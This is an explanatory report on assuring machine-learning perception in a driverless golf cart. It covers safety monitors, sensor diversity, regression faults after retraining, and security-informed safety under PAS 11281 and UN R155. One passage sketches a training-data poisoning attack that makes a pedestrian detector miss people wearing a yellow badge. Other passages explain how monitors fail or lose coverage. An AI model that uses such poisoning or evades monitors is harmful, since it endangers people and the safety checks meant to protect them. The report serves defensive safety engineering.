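A safety monitor must detect when the system is about to leave a region of safe operation and then trigger a recovery action, but it does not have to perform the network's task. Bloomfield and colleagues give designers two questions to answer first. Is there a safe and useful region that engineers can describe in terms easier to assure than the network itself? Can the monitor detect the system leaving that region in time to act?

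Suppose the golf cart must brake whenever its LiDAR finds anything ahead within stopping distance. This braking zone depends only on speed and distance, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. With the illustrative brakes described earlier, the cart needs 5.5 metres to stop from 20 km/h. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to confirm an obstacle, the cart travels another 1.1 metres, so the zone must extend at least 6.6 metres. The rule still cannot protect a child who runs out from behind a parked car 4 metres away, and the cart might stop constantly on a winding path between hedges. Driving at 10 km/h shortens the zone to about 2.4 metres and eases both problems, but it makes the taxi slow.

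More sophisticated checks take longer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey of robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, warns that the delay while a monitor diagnoses a problem may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

The templates describe three kinds of monitor, which they also call guards. An environment monitor checks whether the conditions suit the network. Large differences are easy to measure. For example, a light sensor can tell whether it is too dark for a drone's camera. For subtler differences, a developer may train the network to estimate its own confidence. In one such method, the network outputs an answer P and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the training program scores it on

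cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the true answer. If P is 0.3 and T is 1, a confidence of 0.9 gives 0.37, while a confidence of 0.2 gives 0.86, which is much closer to the truth. Low confidence therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, and a separate penalty stops the network from reporting low confidence all the time. After training, c can help to identify inputs unlike the training data. But c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and do so again whenever the network changes.

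A health monitor looks for signs of trouble in the network itself, such as unusual patterns of activity. Bloomfield and colleagues include a method called attribution-based confidence. A program makes many copies of an input, with random changes concentrated on the features that most influenced the answer, and counts how often the answer stays the same. If 92 of 100 altered images still produce the label "person", the confidence is 0.92. The method requires no special changes to the network, so developers can keep using it after updates. Like proofs of robustness, it can miss errors, because a network may give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label every time. The templates therefore recommend using it only alongside other monitors.

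A behaviour monitor checks inputs and outputs against limits, such as a maximum speed. The right limit may depend on the weather, and for complicated behaviour it may be impossible to state one. An erratic network can also stay within the limits. For example, a monitor that reacts only to gaps below 6.6 metres will not respond if the network's estimate of a gap jumps between 8 and 15 metres.

When a monitor raises an alarm, conventional software takes over. It may correct the vehicle's course, slow it down, rely on other sensors, stop it temporarily or end the journey. If every sensor has failed, the software needs a strategy that works without them, such as slowing the vehicle to a halt.

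### The argument for a monitor and reasons to doubt it

The monitor template covers a sensor that contains machine learning. It bases the claim that the system has the required property on the sensor's own performance, the monitors and the recovery actions. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure unremarkable. The hard part is justifying the side claim that the three together produce the property. Among other things, the justification must address common causes of failure, such as a single camera feed that supplies both the network and its monitor.

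The monitors and the recovery software did not use machine learning, because the monitors need more assurance than the sensor does and machine learning might make them impossible to verify.

Their workshops with defence staff and outside experts also produced a list of defeaters (specific reasons for doubt). The table gives five of them, with the suggested responses and examples from the golf cart.

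| Reason for doubt | Suggested response | Example from the golf cart |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor takes too long to check or recover | Simplify it, and raise an alert when it is struggling | The LiDAR should have stopped the cart much earlier in the laboratory |
| An oversensitive monitor makes the wider system unsafe | Weigh false alarms against missed hazards, and simulate the whole system early | One false reading could bring the cart to a complete halt |
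| The monitor does not detect that the system has left the safe region | Define the region clearly, test it and restrict operation | The LiDAR sometimes missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot |
| The monitor and the sensor fail for the same reason | Use different input data and computers, or allow for the dependence in the estimate | Outside the blind spot, the cart used the LiDAR distance to a vehicle only after YOLO had detected it |
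| The monitor becomes out of date as sensors or surroundings change | Deal with this in the separate template for change | Retraining YOLO could change which hazards the LiDAR has to catch |

Several other responses on the list amount to more testing, so they have the same problem of realism. But a monitor that measures distance should be much easier to test than a network that recognises people. According to the templates, even a monitored sensor may not perform well enough for an autonomous vehicle.

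A recent experiment shows how large that problem can be. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a small version of YOLO that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the intended approach. The second compared each image's brightness, colour and other simple properties with those of the training images. The third compared values from inside the network with the ranges recorded when the network was right. In Adelard's terms, the first two are environment monitors and the third is a health monitor.

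Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. With all three monitors, 10.5% of the images had an error that no monitor caught. But the monitors rejected 31.1% of the images even though the network had handled them correctly.

Together the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left uncaught errors on about 12%, so most of the improvement came from using the network less. The health monitor was the most selective, with errors in 38% of the images it rejected, compared with about 22% for each environment monitor.

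The comparison makes the environment monitors look slightly worse than they are. Some rejected images came from outside the intended approach, where a landing system should not rely on the network anyway. The monitor of image properties also caught far more errors when the images were degraded, although under the strongest blur it did so by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate a classification, and they conclude that systems with these monitors would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

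### Why diverse components fail together

Diverse components offer protection without requiring anyone to define a safe region. If two differently built components do the same job, one may work when the other fails. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were not diverse.

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same demand once in a million. Experiments with conventional software have found much smaller gains. Bloomfield and colleagues reproduce results from a NASA-funded study of missile-detection programs, published in 1986, and from a 2008 analysis of a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, diverse programs reduced the failure rate by one or two orders of magnitude. In this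 example, both channels would fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, 10 to 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

One explanation is that some demands are hard for everybody. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But on a hard demand both fail with a probability of 1/10 × 1/10, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000. In general, if θ is the chance that either channel fails on a particular demand, then

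P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence predicts only the first term, so it is right only if every demand is equally hard.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just knocked into its path. Two perception systems with entirely different designs could both lack training for this situation. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is infeasible to demonstrate that failures are independent, for much the same reason that testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability. A developer can at most gain modest confidence in independence or find signs that it is absent.

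Voting among more channels helps, but not with failures that the channels share. In the templates, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, a majority vote raises both to 0.991. Recall is the share of real objects that a sensor finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The recall figure is correct, but the precision figure also depends on how often an object is present, and is correct if that is half the time.

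Now suppose that 5% of objects are of a kind missing from the training data, and all five sensors miss them. Each sensor can still have an overall recall of 0.9, but a majority vote has a recall of only about 0.95. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this danger and ask for evidence that the sensors' errors are independent or that their dependence is limited. They are less worried about rain, because the sensors would probably make different errors, which would reveal that something was wrong.

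### Diversity on the golf cart and a model car

The golf cart measures distance with both a LiDAR and a stereo camera, which work quite differently. Darkness, for example, affects the camera but not the LiDAR, which supplies its own light.

With only two channels, the cart's software could not settle a disagreement by majority vote, so it favoured the LiDAR. If the LiDAR reads 12 metres when the camera correctly reads 6, the cart may brake too late. Always using the shorter distance would be safer, but the camera's readings varied so much at close range that the cart would often stop for no reason. Bloomfield and colleagues say judging the arrangement would require a detailed analysis of how the two channels' failures coincide.

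Outside the blind spot, the two measurements also mattered only if YOLO had detected the vehicle, so measuring distance in two ways gave little protection against a missed detection. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using two different neural networks for detection, though both might have trouble with the same images. They also recommend varying the training data and development tools, buying sensors from different manufacturers, and separating the team that tests a network from the team that builds it. The developer has to weigh the benefits of these measures against the complexity and openings for attackers that they add.

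The project tested an ensemble of networks on a Donkey car, a small radio-controlled car steered by a Raspberry Pi computer. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner, and passed the image to one of two specialised networks, which chose the steering angle. Bloomfield and colleagues report a significant improvement over a single network on an offline test bed, but give no figures. The first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

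They built another ensemble to detect attacks in computer network traffic. They trained one neural network on half the data, picked out the examples for which its output was uncertain, and trained a second on those alone. They could repeat this to add a third. In use, the second neural network runs only if the first one's output is uncertain. This ensemble also did better than a single neural network.

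In both ensembles, the networks divide the work instead of checking each other. A confident mistake by the first traffic network never reaches the second. The results therefore support using specialisation to improve accuracy, but provide little evidence that diverse networks catch one another's errors.

### Errors introduced by retraining

Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to label traffic sessions as clean or attacks, using 40% of a public collection of about a million sessions. They then retrained it on those sessions plus another 40% of the collection, and tested both versions on the same 170,603 held-out sessions.

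Retraining raised the network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, reducing the number of errors from about 3,900 to about 1,700. It corrected about 3,000 errors but introduced 784 new ones, in sessions that the original network had got right. Nearly half of the retrained network's errors were therefore new. Bloomfield and colleagues call such errors regression faults.

The new errors were less than 0.5% of the test, and for many purposes the retrained network would be clearly better. But an argument from diversity also depends on which demands the new errors fall on. Suppose that in 10,000 demands a camera network fails on 100, a LiDAR on 50, and both on 2. Retraining corrects 60 of the network's errors and adds 20, so the network now fails on 60 demands. If the 2 joint failures remain and 5 of the new errors are on demands where the LiDAR also fails, joint failures rise from 2 to 7, even though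 the network makes 40% fewer errors.

These figures are invented, and the project did not study whether this happens in a vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that they had no evidence to rule it out. They found regression faults in retrained ensembles too, and knew of no theory guaranteeing that the benefits of retraining would outweigh the new faults. A developer who relies on diversity would have to measure joint failures again after every retraining, particularly on demands where the other channel is more likely to fail.

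Other researchers call these errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. For the TIGARS network this was about 0.47%. The paper concludes that no single signal reliably predicts which answers a language model will start to get wrong after an update.

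Overall accuracy can conceal the problem. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), on a task quite similar to the TIGARS one, compares two updates that have the same effect on accuracy. One changes one answer in ten from right to wrong, while the other does this to three in ten but also corrects more old errors. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in classifiers are most likely when developers add new categories. An input close to the boundary between two categories is especially likely to flip, because a slight shift in the boundary changes its label.

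*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) outlines the known remedies. A developer can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, use an ensemble, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. Another method starts by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit. In practice it relaxes this requirement into one of several training goals, so it does not guarantee that the rate stays within the limit.

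These remedies would make retraining safer, but the negative flip rate gives equal weight to every answer that retraining turns from right to wrong. For the golf cart, such an error matters far more if the LiDAR would make it too than if the LiDAR would catch it.

### How retraining can weaken a monitor

Retraining can also affect a safety monitor that nobody has changed. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network. Like the golf cart, the car had a separate LiDAR-based monitor that could trigger emergency braking. The monitor contained no machine learning.

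They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. When a version crashed, they replayed the trip with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented is its coverage, so

crash rate with the monitor = crash rate without it × (1 − coverage).

The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

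| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the second, both in normal traffic and with twice as many vehicles. With the monitor, it crashed slightly more often than the second version in normal traffic and 18% more often in the heavier traffic. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones it could not prevent.

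A safety case could easily miss this if developers measured the monitor's coverage once and multiplied it by a new crash rate for each version of the network. Terrosi and colleagues call that solution "illusory". Averaged over their four traffic conditions, using the second version's coverage would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%. They conclude that developers have to assess the network and monitor together after every change, which is much more work.

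The simulated car was far from a finished product. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every 3 kilometres. The monitor made every version safer, but the simulation left out crashes that needless braking might cause, such as a collision from behind. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is in real cars.

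Their finding complicates the common advice to retrain a network on situations its monitor has flagged as unsafe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, says this will improve safety in the long run. But if the retraining corrects only failures that the monitor was already catching, the crash rate with the monitor stays the same. The vehicle brakes less often, which is useful, but it becomes safer only if the network also improves on situations the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues suggest testing whether training on a monitor's alerts would reduce the monitor's coverage even further.

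### The dependability perspective

In their 2024 report, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby generalized the case for monitors into what they call the dependability perspective. Engineers cannot establish by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, because the test would take about 115,000 years. For aircraft, engineers also rely on a thorough understanding of why the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. They propose trusting the AI components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler components that engineers can assure.

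A safety monitor works well if it can observe what it needs without machine learning. For example, a drone can use an AI controller if conventional navigation equipment checks that the drone stays within its permitted airspace and conventional guidance can bring it back.

A self-driving car is harder to monitor. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room to brake, but it needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from machine learning. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the check misses them too. Proving the monitor's code correct does not solve this. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor, written in the proof language Lean, for robots that work alongside people, but the formal model does not cover how the monitor gets its observations from sensors.

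Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to arrange the components. They consider a system with AI perception fully assurable only if it has a backup monitor that uses no AI, such as a simple collision detector with emergency braking. They admit that such a backup is crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Sudden braking is also undesirable as the only response to danger.

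They therefore recommend an intermediate layer with its own AI perception. Suppose the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup would brake hard at the last moment, but the intermediate system could treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes earlier. The intermediate system needs only modest assurance, because its role in the safety case is to make emergency braking rare. Nuclear plants similarly use a limitation system that intervenes before an emergency shutdown is needed.

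In the most elaborate design, the car has several backups, each for different conditions. In traffic it might use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a motorway it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and adjust the speed. Another assured component would have to recognise the conditions and select the backup.

Diverse perception systems also create the problem of combining their results. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and never worked out her path. Developers now use better methods, though Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them. They favour a design in which the car keeps a model of its surroundings, predicts what each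 sensor should detect next, and investigates any large difference. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, for instance, the software might infer that an undetected lorry is hiding it, and slow down or change lanes.

### The case for relying more on the network

The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that developers can make the AI components themselves trustworthy through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. They criticise its proponents for often failing to assess realistically how much harm a system could do and how much confidence in it is therefore needed. But they see merit in both positions and regard them as the ends of a spectrum. They also acknowledge a good argument for using AI in monitors, since better perception can detect danger earlier and allow a gentler response.

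*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a monitor that learns to predict the risk in a component's output, using the same inputs as the component. Adelard, by contrast, chose to keep machine learning out of the monitors. The shared inputs are an obvious common cause of failure for the monitor and the component, but such a monitor could be useful where nobody can define a simple safe region. The runway experiment gives the idea some support, because its most selective monitor learned from the network's internal values.

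A more capable model is not always a better monitor. *WAtcher* (2026) compares ways to predict hazards when a robot handles objects. The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra detected 43 of 57 hazards, while a small monitor trained for the task detected 36. But GPT-6 Astra raised false alarms in 27% of the safe periods, compared with 9% for the small monitor. General-purpose models were also slower, taking a median of 21 to 48 seconds per request in one set-up, while the small monitor added about 0.03 seconds for each action it checked.

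Waymo's driving record is probably the best evidence for relying more on AI. Its driverless cars have had less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in the same cities. That rate is for the whole vehicle, so it does not show how safe the neural networks would be without other protection.

It also falls well short of the target Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind. They think self-driving cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, because the public may be much less forgiving of deaths caused by machines. If a regulator asks only for a car several times safer than a human driver, a developer could support much of its safety case with test results and operating experience. At the level of safety people expect from airliners, that evidence would be far too weak, and the argument for a backup without AI becomes much stronger.

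## Security as part of the golf cart's safety analysis

The argument for safety monitors and diverse components depends on failures happening by accident. A LiDAR and a camera rarely fail together by chance, but an attacker may be able to disable both. Bloomfield and colleagues argue in the seventh TIGARS note that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing" unless it covers security.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their approach security-informed safety, meaning that they account for attackers when managing safety risks. Safety and security engineers have traditionally worked separately, under different standards. The group argues that systems are often not isolated from attackers, though safety engineers often assumed they were because the systems used specially built software or had no connection to the outside world. Autonomous vehicles also rely on data and software of uncertain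 origin.

### How an attack undermines a safety argument

An attack can make two otherwise independent safety barriers fail together. Suppose an engineer has good evidence that the cart's camera and LiDAR make independent errors. If both sensors' measurements pass through the same computer, an attacker who controls that computer can falsify them together, and an estimate that assumes independent errors is no longer valid.

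Hazards that engineers had dismissed as incredible can also become plausible once they consider attacks. Five hundred carts would almost never all brake in the same minute by chance, but if they take instructions from a central server, one false command could make them do so. Engineers cannot use past records to estimate how often this will happen, because attackers learn and their tools improve.

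Some protections work only against accidents. Suppose a message contains the numbers 12 and 5, followed by their sum, 17. If electrical noise changes the 5 to a 9, the sum no longer matches and the software rejects the message. An attacker who made the same change would also change the sum to 21, and the software would accept the message.

### The code of practice

Adelard had already turned these ideas into a code of practice, PAS 11281, before the TIGARS notes appeared. The British Standards Institution published it in December 2018 as *Connected automotive ecosystems*, and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure sponsored it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full British Standard. This one gives recommendations, and anyone who claims to follow it should be able to justify any departures from them.

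The code covers vehicles, roadside equipment, suppliers, repairers and digital services, from design to disposal. The table gives one recommendation from each of its six groups of clauses, with an invented example for a golf cart taxi service.

| Group of clauses | One recommendation | Example for the taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy, organisation and culture | Make a board member or equivalent responsible for the policy | A named director answers for how the company protects its carts |
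| Security-aware development process | Consider technical, social, supply-chain and physical attacks | The team allows for a tricked employee or a substituted LiDAR |
| Maintaining effective defences | Verify the origin and integrity of every update | A cart rejects a version of YOLO without the developer's digital signature |
| Incident management | Assess suspicious events within 24 hours | An engineer promptly investigates an unexplained stop |
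| Secure and safe design | Do not let safety depend on a single component | The cart can detect an obstacle without its camera |
| Contributing to a safe and secure world | Tell other organisations about weaknesses in their products | The developer reports a LiDAR fault to the manufacturer |

When Bloomfield and colleagues applied the code to the cart, they found that the cart's developers had done only preliminary work on security. The project team expected security to receive more attention as the cart matured. Bloomfield and colleagues give no results for individual clauses, so readers cannot tell which recommendations were hardest to meet.

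They conclude that industry will find the code challenging. That may well be right, but one prototype is weak evidence for it, and they accept that a more mature vehicle might have given different results. Two of the note's three authors had also helped write the code, so this was not an independent trial of its usefulness.

### Seven steps, of which the project took one

The note also sets out a risk assessment in seven steps:

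1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the decisions that the assessment will support.
2. Gather existing analyses, decide which threats matter and set criteria for judging risk.
3. Find and resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policies.
4. Examine the architecture for hazards, their causes and consequences, and any existing protection.
5. Develop specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
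6. Rank the scenarios by the capability an attacker would need and the harm that could result.
7. Review the defences, uncertainties and assumptions about attackers, and add controls where necessary.

The project applied only step 4 to the cart, so it produced no ranking of attacks that the developer could use to decide whether to protect the camera or the internal network first.

It also left out step 3, which matters because a security measure can itself be dangerous. BSI gives the example of an access system that stays locked when it fails, which keeps intruders out but could trap people in a fire. A similar conflict would arise on the cart if its software required a password to use an emergency stop.

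### A missing camera image

For step 4, the team used a hazard and operability study (Hazops). In a Hazops, specialists take each connection between components and use a list of guidewords to identify how the data could go wrong, such as by failing to arrive or having the wrong value. They then record the possible causes, the resulting hazard and any protection against it.

The security-informed version includes deliberate acts among the causes and brings security specialists into the review. It can also use extra security guidewords, although the TIGARS team used a standard set. The team focused on the connections around object detection and sensor fusion (the software that combines results from different sensors) because these involved machine learning.

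Bloomfield and colleagues publish one row of the results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What goes wrong | No image arrives from the camera |
| Possible causes | Hardware failure, or tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | Needless emergency stops |
| Mitigations | A cross-check with the LiDAR, and checks before a test |
| Recommended additions | Diagnostics for a failed camera feed and for poor image quality |

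The hazard arises because the cart makes an emergency stop if its adaptive cruise control fails. One stop may be harmless, but frequent stops are dangerous, particularly if other vehicles are close behind.

The two recommended diagnostics detect different problems. If a cable breaks, no pictures arrive, and a check on the camera feed should detect this. If somebody tapes over the lens, the camera may keep sending pictures, all of them black. The feed would then appear to be working, and only the check on image quality would reveal the problem. Checks before a journey would detect tape applied overnight, but not tape applied while the cart waited for a passenger.

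Tampering also changes the estimate of risk. Suppose a camera fails once in 10,000 hours, and 500 carts each run for 10 hours a day. The company should expect about one failure every two days, usually on one cart at a time. But a vandal could cover ten lenses at the same busy junction in an afternoon, and the company can't estimate how likely that is from the hardware failure rate.

The diagnostics would show why the cart had stopped but would not prevent the stop. To avoid stopping, the cart would need another safe response, such as slowing down and relying on the LiDAR for the rest of a short journey.

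The study also found risks in the conventional components. False data sent to the planner, which sets the target speed, could make the cart hit an obstacle that its LiDAR had already detected. It could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that attacks on the machine-learning components are a credible threat if somebody can change their inputs or outputs. The Hazops did not establish how easily an attacker could do that, because it reviewed the architecture and involved no attempt to break into the cart. It was still useful because it led to specific alarms and checks that the developer could add.

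### An attacker who buys a cart

The team assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the system, reasoning that once a vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one, study it and practise on it. The attacker could, for example, use the cart to develop adversarial examples that work against its network.

This assumption is sensible for design because it stops the developer from relying on secrecy. Someone who buys one cart may also find a weakness in the whole fleet. As BSI points out, vehicles of the same design often share vulnerabilities, so an attacker may be able to reach many of them at once. Techniques that once required an expert tend to become packaged tools that less skilled people can use.

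But "sophisticated" attackers vary widely in their resources. BSI reproduces a scale of attackers from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. At level 4, an attacker such as an organised criminal group can spend several person-weeks on a system and use every public attack tool. At level 5, a hostile state can spend several person-years, develop its own attacks and cultivate insiders. BSI suggests that a developer might design a system to resist attackers up to a chosen level and plan how to limit the damage from stronger ones.

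The TIGARS team did not specify what level of attacker capability the golf cart should be protected against. Protection against a hostile state would probably be excessive for a taxi on private property, though it might be reasonable if a city came to depend on the carts. Capability is also a poor guide to how likely simple attacks are, since anyone can cover a lens.

### Applying the code to a prototype

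PAS 11281 works best for a company with established processes, suppliers under contract and products in use. A team with one experimental cart has little of this. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest that such a team consider applying the code partially, to suit the project and its stage in the innovation lifecycle. In the 2019 article, they also recommend linking the clauses to a Claims-Arguments-Evidence case, which would help the team see what it has postponed.

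Under the proposal, a Hazops on a prototype can find problems while they are still cheap to fix, and the team gains experience that it will need later. The proposal is also compatible with the code, which lets developers leave out disproportionate measures if they record their reasons.

If the team postpones security work, it may find some protections hard to add later. On many vehicles, any device on the internal network can send a safety-related command to any other device, which will act on it. Researchers have used this to override safety features, either by plugging a device into the diagnostic port or through a wireless connection to the entertainment system. BSI says that separating trusted from untrusted parts of the network is probably the best solution but is hard to add to an existing vehicle.

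Digital signatures are also hard to add. The golf cart used a CAN bus, a common type of vehicle network whose messages carry only 8 bytes of data. A typical signature takes 64 bytes, so it would fill eight messages, which is impractical for commands that have to arrive quickly.

Applying part of the code is therefore reasonable only if the team chooses clauses by how hard they would be to add later. The prototype's architecture should include network separation, secure updates and protected event records, or at least leave room for them. Annual incident exercises and supplier audits can wait. Bloomfield and colleagues do not rank the clauses this way, though they list research into gradual use of the code as a next step. Without that ranking, a team in a hurry may start with the easiest clauses and have to replace its design later.

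### Vehicle rules in 2026

Manufacturers now face binding rules on cybersecurity. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions for approving a type of vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, and the certificate lasts for up to three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks exhaustively, protect the vehicle against them, test that protection, monitor vehicles for attacks after sale, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle.

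In the European Union, these rules have applied to new types of mass-produced cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2022, and to existing types since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. The date for existing types produced in small series was July 2026. A prototype that stays on private land would not normally need this approval, so the golf cart's developer could still postpone much of the work.

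The agency, which approves vehicles in the UK, says that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. In *PAS 11281*, Stroud (2026) describes that standard as a general framework for managing risk that gives no guidance on specific protections. He argues that PAS 11281 fills this gap and also covers systems outside the vehicle. Stroud works for Adelard and co-wrote the code, but a proposed UN guide to the regulation also mentions it as a possible aid to considering safety and security together. The guide also suggests that manufacturers may use claims, arguments and evidence to justify their design decisions.

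PAS 11281 remains voluntary. A new edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), came out in April 2026 and is free. GEA's *PAS 11281*, a notice inviting comments on the revision, names the National Protective Security Authority as its sponsor. BSI says the revision brings the code up to date with security standards and aligns it with BSI's other documents on self-driving vehicles.

### Attacks on learned components and training data

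The threats listed in the UN regulation include interfering with sensors, replacing them and manipulating the information they collect, though none refers to machine learning or training data. The regulation's example of a sensor attack is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor, but tampering with a camera lens is a similar attack. One suggested defence is to compare data from different sources, much like the LiDAR cross-check in the Hazops.

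An attack on training data is harder to fit into the list. An attacker could add pictures of people wearing a certain yellow badge to the cart's training data, with labels saying that nobody is there. The trained network might perform normally in every test and then miss anyone who wears the badge. The camera would be working and the image would be clear, so neither recommended diagnostic would raise an alarm. The LiDAR could still protect the person if it can stop the cart without waiting for YOLO to detect them.

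UNECE also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to manage risks from suppliers. A manufacturer that relies on a neural network to find pedestrians should therefore include poisoned training data in its assessment. But the regulation doesn't specify a defence against poisoned data, so protection depends largely on the manufacturer's expertise and the questions the approval authority asks.

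PAS 11281 comes somewhat closer. The main clauses of the 2018 edition call for developers to consider contaminated data from third parties, though they do not specifically mention training data. They also cite cameras that read road signs as an innovation that could create new vulnerabilities. The scope of the draft new edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2025), explicitly included computer vision systems that read road signs.

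In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues had listed training data, open-source machine-learning software and complicated development tools among their gaps, as parts of the supply chain that needed attention. However, the Hazops examined data moving through the finished cart, and the note reports no similar study of how the network was trained.

More specific requirements are coming from outside the vehicle industry. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reports that the European standards body ETSI issued baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in December 2025. A second European standard, BSI's *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026), was still a draft in May 2026. Both cover AI in general, so a vehicle developer would have to work out how they apply to a pedestrian detector and its safety case.

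The UN group responsible for the vehicle regulation listed no work specific to machine learning in its report to a September 2026 meeting, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The work it listed covers software identification, approval arrangements, vehicles built in several stages and the separate approval of components.

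## A parcel delivery service and safety after deployment

Most of the TIGARS studies examined the golf cart or one of its parts, but in the second note Bloomfield and colleagues argued that safety requirements should start from the service that a driverless vehicle provides. The third note addressed the related question of how a developer can justify claiming that a system will still be safe after it has changed.

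### When a safe stop is not enough

Suppose a driverless taxi develops a serious fault on a fast road and stops on the hard shoulder. It has done what its designers intended and hit nobody, but its passengers are stranded beside fast traffic, where another driver may run into them. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a safe service would also arrange other transport, recover the taxi quickly, and tell users, managers and maintainers what had happened so that they could make decisions and prevent a second accident.

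Some invented figures show how much recovery time can matter. If 500 carts each run for 10 hours a day and stop with a fault once in 1,000 hours, there will be five such stops a day. If each recovery takes two hours, carts will spend a combined ten hours a day standing where they should not be. If it takes 20 minutes, the total falls below two hours, even though the carts fail just as often.

Bloomfield and colleagues found no automotive standard that focused on the safety or dependability of a whole service. They recommended setting requirements for the service first and then dividing them among the vehicles, roadside sensors and cloud systems. They also wanted the service to be resilient, meaning it could adapt to changes and either continue as far as possible or recover as fast as possible. Events that engineers dismissed or never imagined are much harder to cope with than those they designed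 for, as are failures that arise when several ordinary variations coincide.

### The parcel study

The team tried out its method on a fictional service. A sender puts a parcel in a driverless vehicle and requests delivery by smartphone. The vehicle drives to the recipient, who gets a message and takes the parcel out. If the vehicle breaks down on the way, the operator tries to restart its control system and, if that fails, arranges a replacement.

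The initial specification had ten short entries. One required "adequate responses" to any trouble during delivery and gave restarting and replacing the vehicle as examples. It did not specify who would warn other traffic or what would happen to the parcel in the stopped vehicle.

The team then modelled the service using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Each activity is a box with inputs and outputs and, where relevant, the resources and conditions it needs and whatever controls it. The output of one box is the input of another, and colours show which organisation is responsible for each. For example, "send a replacement vehicle" might need the location of the stopped one. If no other box produces that location, the specification is missing a function. Bloomfield and colleagues report that drawing the model revealed several important missing functions.

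Next, the team compared the service with *Open systems dependability* (IEC 62853, 2018), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard that lists outcomes the people responsible for a system should achieve. The team rewrote the outcomes about responding to failures as requirements for the parcel service. For instance, reducing the immediate harm from a failure became a requirement to resume the delivery and compensate users. If the specification did not meet a requirement, the team changed one or the other, or explained why the requirement would have to wait. By the end, the FRAM model included more than 20 additional specifications.

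The team recorded the results in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), although the project's outline safety case uses CAE. They adapted GSN templates from IEC's standard. Both notations link claims to evidence, but GSN calls the claims goals. The team used colours to show how far the specifications met each goal.

| Colour | Status of the goal |
|---|---|
| Green | The specifications met it completely |
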